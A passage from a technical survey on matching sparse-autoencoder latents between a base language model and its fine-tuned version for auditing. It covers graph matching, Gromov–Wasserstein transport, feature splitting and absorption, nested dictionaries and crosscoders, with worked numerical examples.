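Let $R_{ik}$ be the co-firing of latents $i$ and $k$ in the base dictionary, and $R'_{jl}$ the co-firing of latents $j$ and $l$ in the fine-tuned model's dictionary. Quadratic assignment looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that changes the edges least:

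$$\min_\pi \sum_{i,k}\left(R_{ik} - R'_{\pi(i)\pi(k)}\right)^2.$$

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a version of graph matching to dictionary latents, using the similarity of their directions as edges. It does this because ordinary assignment scores each pair in isolation, so it can scatter a cluster of related latents instead of mapping it to another cluster. The paper tests the method on toy data with 256 latents per dictionary and doesn't check how many individual pairs are correct.

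Gromov–Wasserstein distance replaces the pairing with a transport plan $P$, so latents can have different weights and share partners:

$$\min_P \sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\left(R_{ik} - R'_{jl}\right)^2 P_{ij}P_{kl}.$$

The constraints on $P$ are the same as in ordinary optimal transport, but no term compares latent $i$ with latent $j$ directly.

### Eight perfect pairings

Suppose the base dictionary has latents A, B, C and D. A and B have a co-firing score of 0.6, as do C and D, and no other pair fires together. The other dictionary has the same structure, with latents 1 and 2 in one pair and 3 and 4 in the other. The correct matches are A–1, B–2, C–3 and D–4.

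There are 24 one-to-one pairings. To preserve the edges, A and B must go to 1 and 2 or to 3 and 4, which gives two choices. Each pair can also go in either order, so $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ pairings have a Gromov–Wasserstein cost of zero. Only one of them is correct, and the co-firing scores can't distinguish it from the other seven. The remaining 16 pairings break both edges, and each has a cost of 0.18 when every latent has a weight of 1/4.

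A solver would return one of the eight without any sign that seven others fit equally well. If A stood for refusing requests and C for Python code, an auditor could conclude that the refusal feature had turned into a coding feature.

Exact ties are less likely in a large dictionary with many different edge strengths, but rare latents remain a problem. Ten latents that never fire with any other latent are interchangeable, so they can be paired in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ equally good ways. A latent for a secret trigger could easily be among them if the text contains few triggers.

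### Adding a direct cost

Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*, combines relations with a direct cost $c_{ij}$ between latents of the two dictionaries:

$$\min_P\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}P_{ij} + \alpha\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\left(R_{ik}-R'_{jl}\right)^2P_{ij}P_{kl}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary transport, and setting $\alpha = 1$ uses only relations. Even weak direct evidence can break the tie. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the direct cost is 0.4 for correct partners and 0.5 for all others. The correct pairing then has a total cost of 0.20. The other seven pairings that preserve the edges have a total cost of 0.225 or 0.25, and the 16 that break them have a total cost of at least 0.315.

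Direct evidence about one latent also helps to match its neighbours. If we know only that A matches 1, then B must match 2, and two of the eight pairings remain. Also knowing that C matches 3 leaves only one.

Relations can also correct a misleading direct cost. Suppose B looks slightly more like 3 and C slightly more like 2, so that swapping their partners lowers the average direct cost by 0.05. Ordinary transport would make the swap. But the swap breaks both edges, which raises the relational cost by 0.18, so the fused method keeps the original matching whenever $0.18\alpha > 0.05(1-\alpha)$, or when $\alpha$ is above about 0.22.

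The same preference is a drawback if fine-tuning has changed the relations themselves. Suppose A now fires with C, and B with D, but each latent still represents the same thing. The correct pairing has a relational cost of 0.18, and swapping the partners of B and C reduces it to zero. With a high $\alpha$ and weak direct evidence, the method would swap them and hide the change the auditor was looking for.

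Xu, Luo and colleagues (2019) warn in *Gromov-Wasserstein Learning for Graph Matching and Node Embedding* that noisy edges make matching unreliable. Some edges will also differ between seeds even when the model hasn't changed.

Both objectives so far require every latent to have a partner, so they can't account for a new feature. *Fused Partial Gromov-Wasserstein for Structured Objects* (2025) relaxes this requirement by letting the two sides have unequal total weight, much like the unbalanced transport in the previous section.

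### Why solvers settle for approximations

The Hungarian algorithm is fast because each pair has a fixed score. In graph matching, the value of pairing A with 1 depends on how all the other latents are paired. This is a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *Covariate-assisted graph matching* (2025) reports that exact solutions are possible only for very small graphs. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues, 2025) explains that computing the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is also NP-hard.

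The usual approximation solves a series of easier problems:

1. Start with a plan that spreads each latent evenly over all possible partners.
2. Hold that plan fixed and compute how well each possible pair would fit with it. This gives every pair a score, as in ordinary assignment or transport.
3. Solve the ordinary problem and move the plan towards its solution.
4. Repeat until the plan stops improving, then round it to a one-to-one pairing if necessary.

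For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, the full objective has about $10^{18}$ terms. When the objective uses squared differences, a rearrangement that Vayer and colleagues use reduces the computation to roughly $7 \times 10^{13}$ operations per step.

The procedure can stop at a poor solution. In the four-latent example, the starting plan spreads every latent evenly over all four partners. Every latent has the same total co-firing, so all pairs look equally good from this plan and the first pairing is arbitrary. If the solver chooses A–1, B–3, C–2 and D–4, any move towards that pairing would raise the cost, so it stays at the starting plan. That plan has a cost of 0.135, although eight pairings have a cost of zero.

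Starting from several different plans makes this less likely. Seyedi and colleagues report that such a method consistently came close to the best solution on their test problems. *Covariate-assisted graph matching* instead uses seeds, a few pairs already known to be correct. Another option is to add the smoothing term from ordinary transport, but Xu and colleagues found that this makes the solver sensitive to the amount of smoothing.

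### Aligning the neurons of separately trained networks

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks requires reordering the neurons of one to match the other. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) compares three ways to find the right order.

The first method matches neurons that activate alike on the same inputs. This is an ordinary assignment problem, and each layer can be solved separately. The second method uses only the weights, which act as edges between neurons in neighbouring layers. Reordering one layer changes which weights line up in the next, so the layers have to be solved together. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this joint problem is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Their approximation holds all layers but one fixed, solves that layer as an ordinary assignment problem, and repeats with other layers until nothing changes.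 It usually took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The third method learns the order of the neurons by training. It gave the best results but took far more compute.

Averaging two separately trained ResNets (a type of image classifier) after reordering their units did not increase the loss on a standard set of small images. Matching by weights worked about as well as matching by activations, so relations can be enough to align real networks. But these networks shared an architecture, and the fixed order of their inputs and outputs gave the matching a starting point. Two separately trained dictionaries have no such starting point unless the matching also compares features directly.

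Fine-tuned models rarely need this step because their neurons keep their positions. Pruned models are an exception because removing neurons or layers changes the positions of those that remain. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with two smaller models that Meta had made by pruning it, and identified which Llama 3.1 8B layers the smaller models had probably inherited. An auditor of a pruned model could use this method to recover the original positions before comparing neurons.

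### When relations are the only option

Graph matching is most useful when the two models have no inputs in common. *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025) uses quadratic assignment to match images to text with no known image-text pairs. An auditor might face a similar problem if a developer released co-firing statistics for a dictionary but not the model or the text used to compute them.

A difference in architecture alone doesn't make graph matching necessary, because one can still match latents by when they fire if both models read the same text. Different tokenizers complicate this only slightly. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) aligned tokens from Qwen and Llama models by checking which characters each token covered.

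A base model and its fine-tuned version usually also share a tokenizer and inherited axes. Ignoring these discards the best evidence about which latents correspond. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' responses to the same prompts and notes a similar loss, because Gromov–Wasserstein distance ignores which response answers which prompt.

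### Experiments on layers

Most applications of Gromov–Wasserstein distance to neural networks compare whole layers and use input samples, rather than features, as the nodes. Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, first tested this on a small model trained to do three sums in sequence, where they knew which layer should hold each intermediate result. The distance correctly identified the layers for the first two results, but for the final answer, nine layers were about equally close.

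They then fine-tuned BERT to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive. The original model's 12 layers were fairly similar, but after fine-tuning, layers 9 to 12 differed from the rest. Training only those four layers and the final classifier gave 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for training the whole model. Training only layer 12 and the classifier gave 93.1%.

CKA showed groups of layers similar to those from Gromov–Wasserstein distance, with somewhat more variation inside each group. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also found close agreement between the two measures in language models, using 256 passages of text. Gromov–Wasserstein distance therefore seems to add little to CKA for choosing layers when both models can be run on the same text.

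Gao and colleagues looked at the transport plans for a batch of 16 reviews and found that they didn't match each review with itself. They take this as a sign that simpler distances would struggle. But the layers had processed the same reviews, so the correct correspondence was known, and the plans were wrong about it. This suggests that a plan can be wrong even with 16 nodes, though the distance may still be a useful summary.

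### Fine-tuned checkpoints

No published study seems to use quadratic assignment or Gromov–Wasserstein distance to match dictionary latents, or circuits of connected features, between a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) applies learned graph matching to checkpoints of Pythia 160M, but each graph represents a whole text, and the later checkpoints come from continued training. Cao and colleagues simplify feature circuits, but they use ordinary optimal transport and work within one model.

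The closest evidence comes from studies that first match features by a simpler method and then compare the relations between them. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired latents from the first Gemma 2B model with latents from its instruction-tuned version and kept about half of the pairs. It then measured how well the relations among one model's latents agreed with those among their partners. The score was 0.25, compared with about 0.0004 for random pairs. Relations clearly survived to some extent, but agreement was modest even among the retained pairs. Without a comparison between seeds, it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from fine-tuning. Either way, matching these latents by relations alone would probably produce many errors.

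Specht and colleagues compared four public checkpoints of Tulu 3: the base model (Llama 3.1 8B) and the versions after training on example answers, then on preferences between answers, then on tasks with checkable results. They grouped each model's activations into clusters and measured how much each pair of tokens shared the same clusters. Their score for two models is 1 minus the average difference in this measure over all pairs of tokens. This resembles Gromov–Wasserstein distance with a fixed plan that matches every token to itself, so there is no matching problem to solve.

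The largest change came between the base model and the first fine-tuned version. The last two stages were the most alike, with scores of about 0.85 to 0.86 in most layers. For most pairs of models, the score dropped between layers 14 and 15 and stayed lower until about layer 22.

All the scores were above 0.8, but scores this high can occur by chance. If two models each assigned every token at random to one of 100 equal clusters, a score of this kind would be about 0.98, because most pairs of tokens would be in different clusters in both models. The differences between layers and stages are therefore more informative than the scores themselves. Another limitation is that the text came from Wikipedia, which would rarely activate features specific to an assistant.

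To investigate the drop at layer 15, Specht and colleagues paired individual clusters with the Hungarian algorithm and allowed a cluster to stay unmatched if its matching cost exceeded 0.0025. Layer 15 had more unmatched clusters than layer 14, but one of its highly ranked matches paired "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". The cost formula may explain such errors. Two clusters that each contain 0.1% of tokens and have none in common would have a cost of only about 0.002, low enough to count as a match. A rare new feature could therefore be matched to an unrelated one, so the threshold should depend on cluster size.

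### Larger graphs

Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (Houry, Feydy and Vialard, 2026) describes a solver that handles hundreds of thousands of points in minutes. It alternates between finding a linear map from one space to the other and solving an ordinary transport problem. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of points, and its running time grows with the square of that number instead of the cube.

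Their examples include silhouettes with 177,000 points each, more than the number of latents in many dictionaries. The solver requires edges that behave like squared distances in some space, and the co-firing cost $2(1-\rho_{\mathrm{act}})$ meets this condition. But silhouettes have only two dimensions, and the firing patterns of latents vary across thousands of tokens, so one would probably have to compress the firing patterns first.

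A faster solver makes repeated runs practical, though it doesn't help distinguish between pairings that fit equally well. Houry and colleagues point out that the different solutions a solver reaches reflect the symmetries of the problem. An auditor who had to rely on relations between features could run the solver from many starting plans and trust only the pairs that appear in all the best solutions.

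For an ordinary base model and its fine-tuned version, pairing latents directly and then comparing their edges makes more sense. If a latent for refusals used to fire together with one for weapons and no longer does, that could be an important change even if both latents match their old versions almost perfectly. Repeating the comparison with dictionaries from different seeds would show how many edges change without any fine-tuning.

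## When one feature becomes several: splitting and absorption

A broad latent in the base model's dictionary can reappear as several narrower latents in the fine-tuned model's dictionary. It can also remain but fail to activate in a few cases where a more specific latent activates instead. Both patterns also occur between two dictionaries for the same model, so an auditor who finds either can't assume that fine-tuning caused it.

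### Two examples from first letters

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied latents that detect a token's first letter. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, latent 7112 fired on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, which is fairly harmless as long as one finds both latents.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary for the same model, latent 6510 fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word, fired instead. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed latents one at a time. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, removing the rest of the latent no longer mattered. So latent 1085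 encoded the first letter as well as the word.

Latent 6510 misses some words that start with S, but anyone who read only its strongest examples would think it detects them reliably. A latent that seems to track deception could also miss some cases, perhaps in the one context an auditor cares about.

### Why sparsity training produces them

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length one, and the activation for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. If each direction has its own latent, both latents fire with strength 1 and the penalty for firing is $2\lambda$. A single latent with direction $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs the activation equally well by firing with strength $\sqrt2$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" latent must then not fire on "short". Encoder weights of $f_1 - f_2$ achieve this because they give 1 for other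 S words and 0 for "short".

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result. Suvorikova and colleagues extend it to a general feature that is $c$ times as strong as the specific one. Absorption then saves $\lambda(1 + c - \sqrt{1+c^2})$ per unit of the specific feature, which is positive for every $c > 0$.

A complete split can also reduce the number of active latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation. A latent for commas can represent both "punctuation" and "comma". Once periods and question marks have such latents too, a general punctuation latent becomes redundant.

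The proofs compare only particular solutions, but dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues trained on artificial data behaved as predicted. Absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another, and disappeared when the features were independent. It also appeared when the hierarchy was imperfect, with the specific feature occurring without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 whenever both features were present.

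Training can also favour splitting a feature that has no finer parts. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

A strong penalty can have the opposite effect and merge related features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider $k$ related features that are active at once, such as several kinds of fruit, where each differs from the shared family direction by an amount $\alpha$. With a fixed charge $\lambda$ for each active latent, one shared latent is cheaper than $k$ separate ones when

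$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

In their artificial data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. Because the boundary is so sharp, a small change in the model could mislead an auditor into thinking that a concept had divided. For example, with $k=2$ and $\lambda=1$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.65 to 0.75 moves the boundary from about 0.85 to 1.13, so separate latents now give the lower loss.

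### How often absorption occurs

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each letter and looked for tokens that the classifier got right even though none of the latents for that letter activated. They counted such a token as absorbed if one other latent was slightly aligned with the classifier's direction and affected the model's spelling far more than any other latent did.

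Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, with average rates of up to about 35%. The true rates may be higher, since the measure misses cases where the general latent fires weakly or several latents absorb it together. But Shi and colleagues note that Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and didn't estimate the rate of false positives. The evidence also covers only spelling, and only layers up to 17 in Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has moved the letter information to another token.

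### No single correct level of detail

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing the right dictionary size can't solve the problem, because no such size exists. They compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for the same layer of GPT-2. In the larger one, 657 latents (43%) had a decoder cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one. One of these fired on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information that it had missed.

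Changing the seed mattered much less in this setting. Shi and colleagues report that 94% of the latents in one dictionary of 3,072 had a counterpart in another of the same size trained with a different seed.

Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. A small dictionary might have separate latents for "blue" and "square", while a large one can have a single latent for blue squares, so that one latent fires instead of two. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a small dictionary on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included science, famous people and German. Overall, the small dictionary explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's pieces picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. These results show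 that many latents can be broken down into meaningful parts, but not that GPT-2 itself uses those parts.

Even if both checkpoints have dictionaries of the same size, the dictionaries may differ in level of detail. If fine-tuning adds many features, the same number of latents has to represent more features, and some old ones may be merged.

### A split in numbers

Suppose one latent in the base dictionary fires with strength $z$ on every token that starts with L. In the other dictionary, two latents with the same decoder direction divide these tokens between them, and each fires with strength $z$ on its own part. Let $s$ be the share of the parent's energy (its average squared firing) that falls on one child's part. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the child's activation similarity to the parent is

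$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}} = \frac{s\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z^2]\cdot s\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}} = \sqrt{s}.$$

If the lower-case child has a share of 0.64 and the upper-case child 0.36, their similarities to the parent are 0.8 and 0.6. One-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.7 would pair the parent with the lower-case child and list the upper-case child as new, even if the model hadn't changed.

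Optimal transport does better, since it sends 0.64 of the parent's weight to one child and 0.36 to the other. But with the activation costs from the earlier section, $2(1-\rho_{\mathrm{act}})$, it still charges for the split:

$$0.64 \times 0.4 + 0.36 \times 0.8 = 0.544.$$

The total cost therefore overstates the change too. More children make both problems worse, as these figures for equal shares show.

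| Number of equal children | Similarity of each to the parent | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.37 |

When a latent splits, a child latent needs a share of at least 0.49 of the parent to pass a matching threshold of 0.7. If the parent splits into three equal parts, each child's share is only about 0.33, so none passes, and one-to-one matching produces one lost feature and three new ones.

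A cost based only on decoder direction would be zero in this idealized case, which is correct. But it also would not detect a real change in when a latent fires, so it can't replace the activation cost.

The shares mean little without the transport costs. With one parent and two children, the weights allow only one transport plan, so the shares would be 0.64 and 0.36 even if the children were unrelated to the parent.

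Splits can also build up over a series of checkpoints. Suppose the lower-case child later splits into two equal parts, each with 0.32 of the original energy. Matching consecutive checkpoints gives similarities of 0.8 and then 0.71, and both pass the threshold, but comparing the first checkpoint with the last gives only $\sqrt{0.32} \approx 0.57$. Transport without smoothing handles this better because the shares multiply from one step to the next, as Suvorikova and colleagues prove.

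### The plan for absorption

In an example of absorption, the base dictionary has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", with weights 0.8 and 0.2. In the second dictionary, the "short" latent has absorbed the first letter. Suppose "short" accounts for a quarter of the energy of "starts with S", which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. The second dictionary's weights are then 0.6 and 0.4, and Suvorikova and colleagues show that the optimal plan, without smoothing, is as follows:

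| | "Starts with S", except "short" (0.6) | "Short", including its first letter (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" (0.8) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Short" (0.2) | 0 | 0.2 |

If a fraction $\varphi$ of the general latent's energy has been absorbed, the plan sends that fraction to the absorbing latent, which here is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. Again, the model hasn't changed, but the total cost is about 0.36.

One-to-one matching on firing patterns makes a different mistake here than it does for a split. The similarity is $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ between the two "starts with S" latents and 1 between the two "short" latents. Both pairs count as matches, so the auditor sees no difference and may use the new "starts with S" latent as a detector without noticing the gap.

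The plan also depends on comparing latents by when they fire. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example that compares them by their effects on the output instead, where the general and specific features push the output in opposite directions. The absorbing latent carries both features, so if the general feature is strong enough, this latent pushes the output the opposite way from the old specific latent. The optimal plan then sends the specific latent's weight elsewhere, and the fraction no longer measures absorption.

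### Competition in a full dictionary

Both plans assume that the parent and its relatives are isolated from other latents. In a full dictionary, thousands of latents compete for the same weight, and some of the parent's share can go to latents outside its family. Suvorikova and colleagues limit how much can leak out if one already knows the families. Suppose there are $K$ of them, each has equal total weight in both dictionaries, and every cost between families exceeds every cost within them by at least $\gamma$. The leaked share is then at most

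$$\frac{\varepsilon\log(K+1)}{\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of smoothing. For 1,000 families and a gap of 0.5, the limit is 41% at $\varepsilon=0.03$. At $\varepsilon=0.10$ it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Actual leakage may be much lower, but an auditor can't assume that the shares in a full plan are as accurate as in the small examples.

### Did fine-tuning divide the concept, or did the dictionary?

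Suppose the base dictionary has one latent for refusing requests, while the fine-tuned model's dictionary has one for refusals about weapons and another for refusals about medicine. The model may have learned to treat the two kinds of request differently, or the second dictionary may just describe the same behaviour in more detail. (Crosscoders, the subject of the next section, can produce duplicated latents that raise a similar question.)

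A good first step is to train more dictionaries on the base model, using other seeds and larger sizes. If some of them also separate weapons from medicine, the base model's activations already contained the distinction, and fine-tuning isn't needed to explain the split. If the two latents appear in nearly every dictionary for the fine-tuned model and in none for the base model, fine-tuning probably changed something, though the change may be small and just enough to cross a boundary like the one in *HiPACE*. All the dictionaries should be trained on the same text, because absorption improves sparsity more when the specific case is more frequent.

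The auditor can also match groups instead of single latents. Leask and colleagues link any two latents from different dictionaries whose decoder cosine exceeds a threshold, then treat each connected cluster as a unit. When they replaced whole clusters in a smaller dictionary with their counterparts from a larger one, the reconstructions improved on average. In the idealized split, the parent and both children would form one cluster, so nothing would look new. However, the threshold needs tuning, and Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2. Clustering by direction may also miss absorption, since latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction for "starts with S".

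Absorption leaves another trace in the weights. In the worked example, the general latent's encoder weights changed to $f_1 - f_2$, which point partly away from the "short" latent's encoder weights, while its decoder direction stayed at $f_1$. This mismatch can help find absorbing latents, although it can have other causes.

Once there is a candidate group $G$, one can check whether its members together rebuild the parent's firing. It makes sense to weight each latent by how far it points in the parent's direction:

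$$\hat z_{\mathrm{parent}} = \sum_{i\in G}\langle d_i, d_{\mathrm{parent}}\rangle\, z_i.$$

For the idealized split, this equals the parent's firing exactly, so the similarity is 1 instead of 0.8 or 0.6. It also works for absorption. Latent 1085 had about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine with the "starts with S" direction but fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along that direction. By contrast, if fine-tuning had extended the parent to new inputs and raised its energy by 36%, the similarity would be $1/\sqrt{1.36} \approx 0.86$. The auditor should choose the group on one sample of text and test it on another, because picking the best-fitting latents and scoring them on the same text would inflate the score.

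Even if the reconstruction is perfect, the model may now use the two parts differently. To test this, one can remove each child in the fine-tuned model and compare the effects on the output, then remove the parent in the base model on weapons requests and on medical requests. If removing the parent has the same effect on both kinds of request, but removing the two children has different effects, the model has probably changed how it uses the concept. If removing the parent already affected the two kinds of request differently, the base model's dictionary was just too coarse.

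Even for single models, there is little evidence that the latents a feature splits into have distinct causal roles. Shi and colleagues discuss a case in GPT-2 in which at least ten latents together marked a name's position, each firing on a small and seemingly arbitrary set of prompts. They found no study showing such roles for these latents.

### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

Matryoshka dictionaries, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep the general latents intact. Their training loss adds up the errors of several dictionaries of increasing size, each contained in the next:

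$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert a - \hat a_m\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes ran from 2,048 to 65,536. The small inner dictionary can't rely on specific latents outside it, so a gap in one of its general latents makes its own reconstruction worse.

In the "short" example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent, the full dictionary contains both latents, and the loss at each level includes the penalty for firing. If the latents stay separate, the inner dictionary has an error of 1 and a penalty of $\lambda$, and the full dictionary has a penalty of $2\lambda$, for a total of $1+3\lambda$. With absorption, the inner dictionary's latent does not fire, which leaves an error of 2, and the full dictionary has a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, for a total of $2+1.41\lambda$. Absorption therefore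 gives a lower total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63, whereas in an ordinary dictionary it does so for any positive $\lambda$.

Nested dictionaries reduce absorption in practice. With 40 latents active per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a nested dictionary, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary with a similar design. On average, one latent per first letter was enough, instead of three. The nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. In a model that writes children's stories, an ordinary dictionary's latent for female words did not activate on "Lily" or "Sue", while a nested dictionary had latents for the individual names and a general latent that also activated on them.

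However, the small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging, which means mixing correlated features in one latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that this happens when a dictionary has too few latents, because rebuilding two features imperfectly gives a lower error than rebuilding one perfectly. They trained a single latent on data in which a specific feature accompanied a general one 20% of the time. The latent mostly followed the general feature, but its cosine similarity to the specific feature was about a quarter as large. Nested dictionaries therefore have less absorption but more hedging. Adjusting how much each level counts in the loss improves the balance but removes neither problem.

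Hedging could be especially misleading when comparing checkpoints. If fine-tuning makes a specific feature occur more often with a general one, the general latent's direction will turn towards the specific feature, and the auditor may conclude that the general feature itself has changed.

Nesting also imposes a hierarchy even when the model has none. Shi and colleagues tested dictionaries on artificial data without any hierarchy and report that an ordinary TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the true directions, while a Matryoshka dictionary recovered 0.03%. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same features will reappear across different training runs and sparsity levels. A nested dictionary therefore needs a seed baseline like any other.

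For an audit, nested dictionaries seem most useful alongside ordinary ones. An auditor could first match the inner levels of the two checkpoints' nested dictionaries to see whether a broad concept such as refusal has survived fine-tuning, then look in the outer levels for new special cases. If an ordinary dictionary shows a split but the general latent still matches well in the nested ones across several seeds, the split probably came from the ordinary dictionary rather than from fine-tuning.

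## A single dictionary trained on both models: crosscoders

A crosscoder needs no matching step because it is a single dictionary trained on both models. Each latent has one decoder vector per model, so a latent whose base-model vector is close to zero would seem to represent something that fine-tuning added.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used the original crosscoder method to compare Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They found that about two thirds of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model stood for something the base model also represented. The training loss had made these latents look exclusive. Later versions of the method fix much of this, but a crosscoder can still miss small or rare changes.

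### One encoder, two decoders

Let $a^B$ and $a^F$ be the activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model for the same token at the same layer. The encoder reads both and computes one firing strength for each latent:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^B\cdot a^B + e_j^F\cdot a^F + b_j\right).$$

Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared firing strengths:

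$$\hat a^B = b^B + \sum_j z_j d_j^B, \qquad \hat a^F = b^F + \sum_j z_j d_j^F.$$

The original loss adds up both reconstruction errors and a penalty for firing:

$$\lVert a^B-\hat a^B\rVert^2 + \lVert a^F-\hat a^F\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j\left(\lVert d_j^B\rVert + \lVert d_j^F\rVert\right).$$

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a crosscoder lets the lengths of its decoder directions vary, because each length indicates how strongly the corresponding model uses a latent. The sparsity penalty therefore has to include these lengths.

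The relative decoder norm turns the two lengths into a single score between 0 and 1. Two formulas are in use:

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^F\rVert}{\lVert d_j^B\rVert + \lVert d_j^F\rVert}, \qquad \Delta_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^F\rVert - \lVert d_j^B\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^F\rVert, \lVert d_j^B\rVert)}\right).$$

Both equal 0 when a latent has no direction in the fine-tuned model, 0.5 when its directions in the two models have equal lengths, and 1 when it has no direction in the base model. Minder and colleagues use $\Delta$ and call a latent base-only if its value is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only (here, fine-tuned-only) if it is above 0.9.

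A latent whose direction has length 0.05 in the base model and 1.0 in the fine-tuned model has $R = 1/1.05 \approx 0.952$ and $\Delta = \tfrac12(1+0.95) = 0.975$, so it counts as fine-tuned-only. The choice of formula and cut-off matters for less extreme cases. If the base length is 0.2, $\Delta$ is exactly 0.9, which still qualifies, but $R$ is only 0.83, which falls short of a cut-off of 0.95. That cut-off requires the base direction to be at most 1/19 as long as the fine-tuned one.

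Even with a length of 0.05, a latent that fires with strength 40 still adds a vector of length 2 to the base model's reconstruction. A score near 0.5 also doesn't show whether the two directions agree, so one has to check the angle between them separately.

### How the sparsity penalty invents exclusive latents

The penalty adds the two lengths, which pushes the shorter one towards zero. For the latent above, the penalty per unit of firing is $1.05\lambda$, and removing the base direction would reduce it by $0.05\lambda$. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, that length would be $\sqrt{1^2+0.05^2}\approx 1.00125$, and removing the base direction would reduce the penalty by only a fortieth as much. The sum was chosen to produce exclusive latents. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues on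 Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that the joined length doesn't produce them.

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which this penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength $c$ in one model's activation, and a latent contributes an amount $x$ along the same direction. That model's part of the loss is

$$(c-x)^2 + \lambda x,$$

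which is lowest at $x = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. Let $\lambda = 2$, and let the concept have strength 3 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the base model. The best contributions are then 2 and 0. The latent gets a relative norm of 1, although the base model represents the concept a third as strongly. Without the penalty, $\Delta$ would have been 0.83, too low for the fine-tuned-only label. The base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

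The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder learns two latents for one concept. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way. A single latent with decoder vectors of length 1 in each model adds a sparsity penalty of $\lambda z(1+1) = 2\lambda z$. A base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent that always fire together add $\lambda z(1+0) + \lambda z(0+1)$, which is the same. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favor the single shared latent.

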